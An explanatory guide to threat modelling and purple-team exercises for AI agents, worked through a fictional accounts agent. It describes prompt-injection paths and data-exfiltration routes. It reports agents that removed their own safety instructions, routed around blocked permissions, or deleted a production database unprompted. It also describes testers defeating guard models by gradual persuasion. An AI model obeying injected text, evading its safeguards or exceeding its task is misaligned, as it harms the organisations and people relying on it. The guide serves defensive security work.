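# Purple-team exercises for AI agents, and when a change calls for a new threat model

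## AI agents, threat models and purple teams

In a purple-team exercise, attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work through attacks on a system together to test and improve how well the defenders notice and respond. Security teams developed the practice on ordinary computer networks, and AI agents are a newer target for it. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to reach a goal. Such systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

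The attacks in an exercise come from a threat model, which is a structured record of what needs protection, what could go wrong, how it could happen, and which measures should stop or reveal it. Both the threat model and the exercise describe the agent as it was when the team examined it. Agents change often, sometimes without anyone at the company modifying them, and the team then has to determine how much of its earlier work still applies.

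### How an agent works

For example, an accounts agent at a fictional company reads the mailbox that suppliers write to, looks up invoices through read-only access to the finance system, and drafts replies. A clerk reads each draft and either sends it or discards it.

Suppose a supplier emails to ask why the company has not paid invoice 4417. An ordinary program assembles a prompt for the language model from the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the text of the email. The model cannot open the finance system itself, so it outputs text that names a tool and its parameters (invoice lookup, number 4417), and the program runs the lookup. Temporal's programming tutorial *Basic agentic loop with Claude and tool calling* shows this division of labour in code. The lookup returns a record with no purchase-order number, and the program adds this result to the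 prompt and runs the model again. The model may then request the original order, or draft a reply if it has enough information. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" for those in which developers have fixed the steps in code. The difference matters a good deal to testers because they can read a workflow's possible paths in its code, whereas an agent's path is determined as the model runs and depends at every step on what the last tool returned.

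### Tools, permissions and integrations

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching a database or sending an email. A permission is what the agent's credentials allow it to read, change or send through its tools. The accounts agent's lookup tool only reads invoices, but if it logs in with credentials that can also edit them, a flaw in the tool might allow edits. If the credentials are read-only, the finance system rejects any edit, whatever the model writes. A line in the standing instructions such as "never change an invoice" can't guarantee this, because the model may not follow it.

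An integration is a connection between the agent and another system, data source, tool server or agent. The accounts agent has two, the mailbox and the finance system. Broad permissions can increase the harm from a compromised integration, as in a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action was taken under the trusted agent's own identity.

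Many integrations now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A connector inside the agent's application fetches a list of tools from the server, the model reads their names and descriptions, and the connector sends back a call with the name of one tool and its arguments. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the current version, released on 28 July 2026, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits. Downloads are not a reliable measure of working deployments, but the standard is plainly in wide use.

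This convenience brings a risk, because whoever runs the server writes the tool descriptions, and that is often another company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification therefore says that developers should treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and should get the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. The specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles itself, so each company that builds on MCP has to enforce them.

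### Untrusted input and prompt injection

Untrusted input is any text or data reaching the agent that an outsider could have written or altered. This includes every supplier email and its attachments. It also includes a free-text invoice field that a supplier filled in, even though the agent reads it from the company's own finance system, where it looks like internal data.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in what the agent reads so that the agent acts on them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), describes a recruiter's system in which a model scores CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. People in the field call this variant indirect prompt injection because it works without access to the recruiter's system.

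Older software has a similar-looking weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix may ever exist for prompt injection. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Filters and training can make an attack harder but can't rule it out, and an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways.

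He would rather see developers use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and he recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the accounts agent could look up only one supplier's invoices while handling an email from that supplier. If the email asked for a competitor's prices, the finance system would block the lookup even if the model attempted it. The invented company's agent can instead read every invoice, and the last safeguard is the clerk who checks its drafts.

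### What a threat model contains

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to identify what they are protecting before they consider attacks. For the accounts agent, that means the suppliers' bank details and prices, and their confidence that a message from the accounts department is genuine. The record then lists the actions the agent must never take, such as disclosing one supplier's data to another. It also lists the places where untrusted input enters, the tools and permissions the agent can use, and the points at which a person must approve something. Microsoft's security staff insist that the record describe the system as it actually operates, because design documents tend to simplify.

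From these parts the team can write out attack paths. An attack path is a sequence of steps from an entry point to a harmful result. One for the accounts agent might run as follows:

1. Someone with access to a supplier's mailbox sends an invoice as a PDF, with an instruction hidden in it.
2. The agent reads the PDF and looks up another supplier's invoices.
3. It puts that supplier's bank details and prices into a draft reply.
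4. The clerk, in a hurry, sends it.

Next to the attack path, the team records what should block it (here, only the clerk) and what should reveal it, such as an alert when the agent looks up a supplier other than the one who wrote. The second entry is easy to omit, but the blue team has nothing to test without it.

Teams also have to rank the paths. The traditional method is to multiply impact by likelihood. Microsoft rejects this for very large systems, where a one-in-a-million behaviour may occur thousands of times a day, and instead uses impact to set the priority and likelihood to choose the kind of response. The accounts agent handles only two hundred emails a day, so it would meet a one-in-a-million accident about once in fourteen years. But an attacker can keep rewording and resending an email until it works, so for deliberate attacks Microsoft's advice holds for a small deployment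 too.

### Red, blue and purple teams

*Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the red team as a group authorised to imitate a real adversary's attacks on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The blue team defends the organisation's systems over a significant period, under realistic conditions, while a neutral group referees. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) likewise stresses that a red team should give the defenders feedback they can use, as well as trying to break in.

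When the red team works in secret, it learns which paths reach a harmful result, and the blue team learns whether it would have noticed but gets the details late. Purple teaming removes the secrecy. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), written for tests of financial firms under European rules, describes it as a collaborative activity that can range from a tabletop discussion to specific technical tests. The attackers explain their tactics and objectives to the defenders, and the two teams look for weaknesses in protection and detection together. A control team authorises the exercise, sets its limits, oversees the work and can stop it. "Purple" refers to red and blue working jointly, usually without a separate purple team.

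At the invented company, the red team might send the PDF with the hidden instruction, and the agent drafts a reply containing another supplier's prices. The blue team checks its logs and finds an ordinary email from a known supplier in the mail log and a permitted lookup by a permitted account in the finance log. No alert has fired, and nothing in either log links the lookup to the email that prompted it. The blue team adds that link, writes an alert based on it, and asks the red team to send the PDF again. If the test had been secret, the blue team would have learned of the gap from a report some weeks later.

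Openness also has a drawback, since defenders who know that an attack is under way cannot find out whether they would have spotted it without being told. The ECB therefore does not let purple teaming replace the confidential test.

Two other kinds of test often go by similar names. In a penetration test, testers search within an agreed scope for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, then list what needs fixing. The defenders need not take part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend penetration testing and red-team exercises as distinct measures. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, also lists penetration tests of AI applications in its *AI Red Team Services* separately from exercises in which a blue team detects and responds. A model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or attacks that researchers run against a model to obtain a score. Researchers can use it to compare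 models, but it does not include the company's permissions, logs or clerk.

| Activity | Do the defenders take part? | What the organisation gets |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Not necessarily | A list of exploitable weaknesses |
| Secret red-team test | Yes, without knowing it | Evidence of whether they notice and respond unprompted |
| Purple-team exercise | Yes, openly | Attack paths traced from both sides, and better detection |
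| Model benchmark | No | A score for comparing models |

A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a deployed agent will perform. Abuadbba and colleagues observe that most security evaluations of AI take place in controlled environments that lack the complexity of live networks. They write about language models that assist security teams, but the six agencies similarly report that the results of tests on agents can change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions.

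### Why agents strain both practices

Threat modelling developed around software that does the same thing each time it receives the same input, but agents' behaviour varies. The six agencies attribute this variation to randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context and changes in the data the agent processes. This can make an exercise's results misleading. If an attack on the accounts agent works one time in twenty, a single attempt will fail 95 times in 100, and ten independent attempts will all fail about 60 times in 100. The same problem affects retests after a repair. If the PDF fails the second time, the repair may have worked, or the model may simply have behaved differently.

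Text can also work as an instruction to an agent. In conventional software, a threat modeller can concentrate on the places where input might run as code, but any sentence an agent reads may be an entry point. Defenders may also find none of the familiar signs of an attack, such as malware or a stolen password, because an authorised agent is using an authorised tool for the wrong person.

Agents can also change quickly. Microsoft lists growth through tools and memory among the main reasons why older threat models work poorly for AI systems, because a failure can spread quickly from one component to the next. A developer may need only a few lines of configuration to add a tool. With MCP, the change can come from outside, since a server's operator can alter the tools it offers and the agent's application will pick up the changes the next time it fetches the list.

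The invented company makes three changes to its accounts agent. It first adds a tool that sends email without approval, to save the clerk's time, so an attack that could once produce only a draft can now send an email to a supplier. Later it connects the agent to a document-signing server run by another firm, so the agent reads tool descriptions written by outsiders and can commit the company to contracts. Finally it replaces the language model with a newer one. The tools and permissions stay the same, but the agent may handle the same malicious PDF differently.

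The company therefore has to work out how its red and blue teams should test the agent together as deployed, with its actual permissions, logs and people. After each change, it also has to work out which conclusions from that test still hold.

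## Writing a threat model that can be tested and compared

The company can tell which conclusions still hold after a change only if the threat model's entries are specific enough to be wrong. An entry such as "Risk: prompt injection. Mitigation: human oversight" fits nearly every agent in use. It contains no specific attack for the red team to try, and it will still look correct after the company has removed the human oversight. A useful entry describes an attack route through the agent and the facts about the agent that the defences along that route depend on.

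### From assets to attack paths

A threat model starts with a list of assets and a list of actions the agent must never take. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. Each forbidden action should be an event that somebody could observe, because a rule such as "the agent must never act inappropriately" is hard to test. If the rule is that the agent must never send a message containing one supplier's prices to another supplier, a red team can try to make that happen and a blue team can look for it in the logs.

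Next, the team should list the parts of the agent as it runs: the model and its version, the standing instructions, the tools and their descriptions, the credentials, any memory kept between tasks, and the integrations. The team should copy these from the live configuration and check in the finance system what the agent's account is allowed to do. The code that assembles the prompt needs the closest reading because, according to Microsoft, trust assumptions build up there unnoticed. For example, if the accounts agent's program pastes in the whole email thread instead of only the latest message, anyone who ever replied to that thread may have written part of what the model reads.

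The team marks every place on this inventory where untrusted input enters. For the accounts agent, these places now include the quoted thread as well as the emails, attachments and invoice field already named. Microsoft's rule is to treat every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

The team then traces paths forward from each mark and backward from each forbidden action. Some paths involve no attacker. For example, the model may confuse two suppliers with similar names, and a clerk who has read a hundred good drafts that day may approve the bad one without checking it closely.

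Finally, the threat model lists a preventive control and a detection for each path, along with the assumptions behind both. The red team will later write its scenarios from these entries.

### MATRA and the OpenClaw case

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of analysis into a four-stage method with scores, adapted from a NIST guide to risk assessment. The paper demonstrates the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run shell commands, browse the web, edit files and send messages. In the modelled deployment, a lone developer runs an online booking business. OpenClaw answers customer support email, queries the live customer database and takes the developer's instructions over Telegram. The scores are expert ratings, not measured attack rates.

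In the first stage, system analysis, the analyst draws a data flow diagram that maps the processes, data stores and outside parties and marks where trust changes. In the OpenClaw case, this produced a list of seven assets, including the credentials, the agent's memory and the database. The list also includes the customers, because the agent can write to them in the developer's name.

In the second stage, the system's owner rates how badly the business would be hurt if a given threat source broke each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability, using Low, Moderate or High. The owner considers only threat sources with a plausible motive and a way in. Here those were a malicious customer, a competitor and an opportunistic outsider, plus accidents. This stage produced nine impact scenarios, eight of them rated High.

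The third stage builds an attack tree for each scenario. The harm sits at the root. Below it are the objectives, all of which must succeed, then the techniques for reaching each objective, and at the bottom the vectors, meaning the concrete forms a technique can take in this system. To steal customer records, a malicious customer has to redirect the model and also get the data out. For the first objective he could send a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. For the second there are several exits:

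- a shell command that sends the data to a web address;
- an email from the agent;
- a Telegram message containing an image address with the data packed into it, which the app fetches without a click;
- an ordinary link in a Telegram message, which someone has to click.

In the last stage the analyst rates the likelihood of each vector from two judgements: whether the attacker has the skill it needs, and how likely it is to succeed against the existing controls. Accidents have no attacker to assess, so the analyst instead judges how often the error would occur anyway. The ratings then combine by a simple rule:

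*scenario likelihood = the minimum, over objectives, of the maximum vector likelihood within each objective*

The calculation uses the maximum because an attacker will pick the easiest vector, and the minimum because the attacker must achieve every objective. Scoring Low, Moderate and High as 1, 2 and 3 and multiplying likelihood by impact gives a risk score of up to 9.

With OpenClaw's default settings, both objectives for stealing customer records are rated High, and so is the impact, which gives a score of 9. The developer could block the first exit by running the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with no network access. However, the message tool runs outside the sandbox and Telegram still fetches images, so the maximum for "get the data out" stays High and the score stays at 9. The score falls to 3 only if the developer also restricts whom the agent may email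 and strips addresses that carry data from its replies. The injection remains just as likely, because the agent still has to read customers' emails.

| Harm and source | Default score | Added control | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen, malicious customer | 9 | Network sandbox alone | 9 |
| Customer records stolen, malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox, email allow-list and cleaned output | 3 |
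| Booking records corrupted, accident | 6 | Read-only database role | 3 |
| Booking platform overloaded, competitor | 9 | Limits on query time, query cost and connections | 3 |

The third row shows why least privilege matters, meaning that an agent gets only the access its task needs. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the model writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition. The command removes paid bookings too, and the system starts issuing refunds. A read-only role would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from doing what the developer asked. For tasks that need write access, Van hamme and colleagues propose having a person confirm each change before the database commits it.

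These numbers are less firm than they look, because the scenario is rated High only by taking the worst impact rating across all threat sources. The owner rated accidental corruption of the database as Moderate. With that rating, the default score would have been 4 and the score after the repair 2. The paper also acknowledges that the rule can understate risk when several moderate paths interact, so it recommends looking at the whole set of feasible vectors as well as the easiest one.

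The tree is more useful than the score for comparing versions of an agent. Blocking the shell command was a real improvement, but the score stayed at 9, and it would also stay at 9 if a change opened a fifth exit. The tree has levels for harms, objectives, techniques and vectors but none for what would reveal the attack, so a purple team has to add that level.

### What STRIDE, OWASP and MAESTRO add

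MATRA's analysts draw their techniques from published catalogues, so a tree will miss any technique that is neither in those catalogues nor known to the analyst. Three other aids help find threats in different ways.

STRIDE is the oldest of these methods. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a blog post by the security vendor Bishop Fox. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team takes each part of the data flow diagram and asks which of the six apply. This works better on the accounts agent than STRIDE's critics suggest. A forged supplier address is spoofing, and leaked prices are information disclosure. If a supplier can use the agent's access to every invoice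 by sending it an email, that is elevation of privilege, even though no one has stolen a password.

STRIDE still fits agents awkwardly. Bishop Fox points out that it expects each part of the diagram to be a process, a data store, a data flow or an actor, whereas an agent is all four at once. The six categories also describe attacks, so a team using only these could easily miss the cancelled bookings. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends the categories to machine learning. For example, tampering includes poisoning training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules. That helps a team that trains its own models, but the invented company rents one.

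OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guides, wrote its catalogue for agents specifically. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists seventeen threats, numbered T1 to T17, and sorts most of them under six questions:

1. Does the agent decide its own steps?
2. Does it rely on stored memory?
3. Does it act through tools or integrations?
4. Does the system depend on authentication?
5. Does it need people to do its work?
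6. Do several agents interact?

For the accounts agent, the answers to the second and sixth questions are no, assuming it keeps nothing between emails, so the team can set aside memory poisoning and attacks between agents. The fifth answer is yes, which raises two threats that a software engineer might not think of. An attacker can overwhelm the reviewer with so many requests that she approves them without reading (T10), or use the agent to mislead her (T15). In OWASP's example of T15, an assistant replaces a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the user, who trusts the assistant, makes the transfer.

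OWASP deliberately follows no single modelling method, partly because methods can put newcomers off. It leaves ordinary software weaknesses to its other guides. A team therefore gets a good list of things to ask about, but still has to draw the diagram, work out the paths and do the ranking.

MAESTRO covers much more. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem of users and other agents. The team looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an intruder gets in through the hosting infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model. By checking each layer, the team can find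 threats in places that an attack path starting from an email would never reach, such as the accounts agent's logs, which will hold suppliers' bank details if the blue team records full prompts there.

Covering all this takes work. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a community playbook, has ten phases. In one, the team checks every layer against OWASP's first fifteen threats, another catalogue and four risk factors. In the next, it plans four kinds of controls for each threat it found. There is some evidence that the approach can help teams find real weaknesses. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied the seven layers to a prototype network-monitoring agent and confirmed two threats in practice. Replayed traffic overloaded the agent, and a tampered log corrupted its memory. This result doesn't establish that a method that requires less work would have missed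 those threats.

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Familiar attacks on each connection | Model errors with no attacker | Six categories over one diagram |
| OWASP's threat list | Agent-specific threats, including those aimed at reviewers | Ordinary software flaws, and which threat matters most | Six questions, then the threats they point to |
| MAESTRO | Threats in hosting, logs and supply chain, and attacks across layers | The few paths that matter, until someone ranks a long list | Ten phases in the community playbook |
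| MATRA | Complete routes to a named business harm | Techniques absent from the catalogues; spread between agents | Impact ratings from the owner, then a tree for each scenario |

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) is the widest comparison so far, scoring sixteen frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic security work came first with 65.3% coverage. The frameworks did worst on threats from agents' unpredictability, averaging 1.231 on a three-point scale where the researchers expected at least 2. A generative model drafted the threat list, a single certified specialist did the first expert review, and the threats are specific to multi-agent systems. The paper also reports that no framework reached majority coverage in any single category, so the 65.3% is better used to rank OWASP's work against the other frameworks than to estimate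 the share of threats it addresses.

For one agent with a few tools, it makes sense to build MATRA's trees for the worst harms and use OWASP's six questions to look for missing branches. MAESTRO becomes worth the effort when several agents share data or the company runs its own models. A team that uses it should note the version. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June, has ten layers where the original had seven, so threat models built on the two versions won't match layer by layer.

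### Ranking the paths

MATRA scores threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, and the MAESTRO playbook also ranks them by a product. Microsoft ranks them by impact, and objects that in a product a small likelihood can offset a large harm. In MATRA, a High-impact event of Low likelihood scores 3, the same as a Low-impact event of High likelihood. For the accounts agent, a leak of every supplier's bank details could score the same as a misspelt greeting, whereas Microsoft would rank the leak first. Rare, severe failures may then rely on manual escalation and human review, while common ones need automatic controls. Every threat gets a response plan, however unlikely it is.

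A likelihood of "Low" is also ambiguous unless the team states whether it refers to a single email or to an attacker who keeps resending it.

The OpenClaw case also shows a weakness in Microsoft's approach. Eight of the nine scenarios had High impact, so ranking by impact alone would have given the developer eight equal first priorities. The ranking also would not have reflected any of the repairs, because the read-only role and the query limits lowered only the likelihood.

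A team can combine the two by using impact to set the broad order and to determine which paths it may never drop. Within one impact level, the team can use likelihood to choose what to fix first. The change in likelihood after a repair gives a rough sign of progress, which an exercise can then check.

The ranking formula in the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* multiplies severity, likelihood and the gap in implementation, then divides by cost. This can put an expensive repair for a rare disaster far down the list. The playbook also includes a safeguard worth borrowing, which requires at least one preventive and one detective control for every threat of High or Critical severity, regardless of rank.

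### The accounts agent's paths and assumptions

For the invented company, the result might be five paths resting on four assumptions:

- **A1.** No message leaves without a person's approval.
- **A2.** The agent's finance credentials are read-only.
- **A3.** The log links each invoice lookup to the email that prompted it.
- **A4.** The clerk has time to read every draft, at about two hundred a day.

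| Path | Preventive control | Detection | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions hidden in a supplier's PDF put another supplier's prices into a draft | Clerk reads the draft | Alert when the agent looks up a supplier other than the sender | A1, A3, A4 |
| 2. Text in an invoice field tells the agent to mark the invoice as approved | Read-only credentials | Alert on refused edits from the agent's account | A2 |
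| 3. A fraudster uses a supplier's mailbox, and the draft presents new bank details as confirmed | Staff ring a number already on file before changing an account | Alert when an account changes shortly before a payment | A2 |
| 4. The model confuses two suppliers with similar names | Clerk reads the draft | Same alert as path 1 | A1, A3, A4 |
| 5. An attacker floods the mailbox until the clerk approves without reading | Daily limit on drafts per sender | Alert when approvals speed up sharply | A1, A4 |

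Most of these assumptions cause trouble because they sound too obvious to write down. In the earlier joint test, which revealed the missing link between the two logs, the team relied on A3 without knowing it. If the team had written A3 down, someone could have checked it against one day's logs before the red team sent anything.

A good assumption is a plain statement about the system, with a note of where to check it. A1, "No message leaves without a person's approval," is a better assumption than "There is human oversight," which is too vague. A1 is stronger with a note that the agent's mailbox credentials can create drafts but cannot send them. If its only support were a line in the standing instructions, readers could see that weakness from the note.

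Approval can also fail in ways the sentence doesn't cover. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that label direct changes to a live database "Update customer record". They also describe systems that proceed automatically when no reviewer answers in time, which an attacker can exploit by submitting a request on a Friday. The company should add that the clerk sees the full message and its recipient, and that a draft nobody has reviewed stays unsent.

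Other assumptions explain why a path is missing from the table. No row begins with a poisoned memory, because the agent keeps no memory, and no row begins with a malicious tool description, because the company writes every description itself. These assumptions belong on the list too, as A5 and A6. Nothing in the table depends on them, so if they weren't listed, a later reader couldn't tell whether the team had ruled those paths out or forgotten them.

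The company can now check its three planned changes against the list. The tool that sends email without approval makes A1 false on the day it goes live. Paths 1 and 4 lose their only preventive control, and on path 5 the attacker no longer needs to tire the clerk out. The document-signing server makes A6 false, since another firm now writes some of the tool descriptions. The existing rows are still correct, but a kind of path that the team had excluded is now possible, and the team has to work out how many new paths there are. The new language model contradicts nothing on the list and shows up only as a new version number in the inventory, so a list of assumptions cannot replace the rest of the record.

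That whole record is the baseline, meaning the last fully reviewed version of the agent and its threat model. It contains the inventory, the diagram or trees, the table of paths and the assumptions. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* recommends keeping the threat model in version control beside the code, with its date, its analysts, what they left out of scope, and what changed from the previous version. Under this process, the team also confirms in the code and configuration that each control exists. If a supplier won't show its code, the team counts the control as planned, not implemented, unless an audit report or the supplier's formal attestation supports it.

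## Choosing and writing the attack scenarios

The accounts agent's threat model has five attack paths, and an agent with a few more tools could easily have fifty. A joint exercise has time for only a few, so the company chooses which to test and writes a scenario for each. The scenario describes the attack path, the prevention and detection the teams expect, and the condition under which they will stop.

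### Choosing the paths

The first criterion for choosing among the paths is impact. Path 2 could lead the company to pay an invoice nobody checked, path 3 could send a payment to a fraudster, and path 1 could expose a supplier's prices and bank details. Path 4 exposes the same kind of data, but only to a supplier that happens to have a similar name. Path 5 does no damage by itself and only enables another attack.

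Among the high-impact paths, the team should prefer those where it doubts the preventive control. Path 2 depends on read-only credentials, which an engineer can check in ten minutes by logging in as the agent and trying to edit a test invoice. The refused edit should also trigger path 2's alert, so the exercise doesn't need to include that path. Path 1 depends on a clerk who checks two hundred drafts a day, and path 3 depends on staff calling a supplier before changing its account, even when the supplier sounds impatient. The team can't tell from a configuration file whether people will do these things, so paths 1 and 3 are better choices for the exercise.

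Another reason to pick a path is that its alert has never fired. The earlier joint test used a single PDF to test path 1's alert. Nobody has yet tested the alerts for an account change shortly before a payment or a sudden rise in approvals.

Recent incidents can raise a path's priority. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker hides an instruction in an email, and when the user later asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant sends earlier emails and attachments outside the company. This is close to path 1, except that there is no clerk who could stop the attack.

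The team can also save work by looking for steps that several paths share. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, mapped incidents involving the OpenClaw assistant as attack flows. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, uses "chokepoint" for the techniques that attackers relied on in those flows. For the accounts agent, the obvious candidate is the lookup of a supplier other than the sender. Paths 1 and 4 both include this step, so one scenario can test the alert for both.

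For these reasons, the company would choose paths 1 and 3. It could run path 1 while the clerk's queue is unusually full, which also covers part of path 5.

### What testers found in real agents

Testers outside the company have published what tends to fail, which gives the team something better than a hunch when it decides which controls to doubt. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the chip maker's red team reports on "multiple" agents it assessed over six months, without an exact count. They ranged from interactive coding tools to always-on assistants, and most were connected to a chat service. When an agent proved exploitable, the team typically saw the same failures:

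- people who should not have had access to the agent could use it, and so could use the credentials it held;
- the agent's tools could run arbitrary code;
- nothing limited the agent's outgoing network connections;
- the agent could read passwords and access tokens in plain text.

The first failure applies to the accounts agent, because anyone who writes to the supplier mailbox triggers the agent, which can access every invoice. NVIDIA recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the person invoking it, which is close to David C's advice. The second failure doesn't apply, because no tool here runs code. The third needs a quick check before the exercise. Data should leave only with the clerk's approval, but if her mail program loads remote images when she opens a draft, some could leave before she approves anything.

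The testers also report which controls hindered them. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. When outgoing connections were limited, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself, which was slower and made their attacks less reliable, although they still got some agents to reveal credentials in the chat. Written safety instructions worked poorly, as did second models that judge the first one's input or output. Testers got past both by giving the agent a plausible reason or by leading it on gradually. NVIDIA includes its own sandbox among the remedies, so readers may discount that recommendation, but the ranking of what slowed the testers down is useful for filling in "expected prevention" on a form.

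A law firm's 2026 account, published by Mondaq, describes a test of one consumer assistant for everyday personal and business tasks. The firm's testers took full control of the environment the agent ran in, using only the chat window available to any customer. They then removed the agent's safety instructions, which were in ordinary text files that its own account could edit. The agent carried out much of the attack itself. When it lacked a permission or couldn't reach the outside network, it tried other routes until one worked, and it presented each step as help for the user. The firm attributes this to a configuration that told the agent to act autonomously and be resourceful.

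The firm sells such assessments, and a result from one product can't show how common the behaviour is. Its list of recurring problems does overlap with NVIDIA's, since both include exposed secrets and overly powerful tools. But both groups worked mostly with agents that an attacker can talk to directly. A supplier who emails the accounts agent gets a reply only when the clerk sends one, so gradual persuasion would be slower and easier to notice.

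### Which threats researchers have tested

The company can also find out whether researchers have already tested a path on other agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and sorts their threats into 32 families. It also looks closely at 22 studies that carried out at least one attack on an agent and released code, prompts or data. These studies concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. They pay less attention to attacks on human oversight, compromises that persist across sessions, and governance failures. Of the 22, sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven tested a defence.

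Path 1 falls in the well-tested area. AgentDojo, one of the 22 studies, has 629 security cases and hides instructions in the data that tools return in simulated email, banking and travel systems. Such work already shows that hidden instructions do redirect agents, so the company can use the exercise to test its own clerk and alert, which no benchmark includes. The company has much less research to draw on for path 5. The survey lists overloaded reviewers as a threat, but the 22 studies cover human oversight thinly, so the company has to find out for itself how its clerk copes with a full queue.

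Baek and colleagues caution that an area with few studies among the 22 may be better covered elsewhere, because they left out studies without public material, however good the experiments. They also caution that a heavily tested threat isn't necessarily solved, since most of the studies measured only attacks.

### OWASP and ATLAS as coverage checks

Choosing by impact and doubt works only on paths the team has already thought of. Two public lists can help it find others.

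One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December. It is shorter than OWASP's list of seventeen threats, and more than 100 people contributed to it. OWASP itself describes the Top 10 as "a clear starting point". Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, sets out the ten categories with an example of each. The team takes them one at a time and notes which path or assumption deals with each. For the accounts agent the result looks like this:

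| OWASP category | Where the threat model deals with it |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Paths 1 and 2 |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Path 1, through a permitted lookup |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Paths 1 and 2 |
| ASI04 Supply chain | A6 covers tool descriptions, but nothing covers the rented model or the software that reads PDFs |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Nowhere; no tool runs code, but nobody wrote that down |
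| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A5 excludes stored memory; path 1 covers PDFs but not the quoted email thread |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Nowhere; the agent works alone, but nobody wrote that down |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | The same |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Paths 3 and 5 |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Nowhere |

Most of the gaps take only a line to fix. The company adds A7, "No tool runs code", and A8, "The agent exchanges no messages with other agents". It also lists the rented model and the PDF software in the inventory as things an outsider could alter.

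ASI10, which covers agents that depart from their purpose, needs a new path. In the example Sotiropoulos gives, a coding agent invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database, with no outside attacker involved. Path 4 doesn't fit because there the model confuses two names while doing what someone asked, and no other path describes an agent that understands the request but does more than it should. The company adds path 6, in which the agent lacks a piece of information, searches other suppliers' records for it without being asked, and uses what it finds in a draft. The preventive control is again the clerk, and the detection is the alert on lookups. The agent in the law firm's assessment behaved in much the same way when it met an obstacle, so the company includes path 6 in the exercise along with paths 1 and 3.

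MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems. It is more detailed than OWASP's list, so a team can use it for the individual steps of an attack path. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, including a new one for poisoning an agent's context through a thread. That entry would give a team that had only considered a poisoned PDF a reason to test the quoted email thread too.

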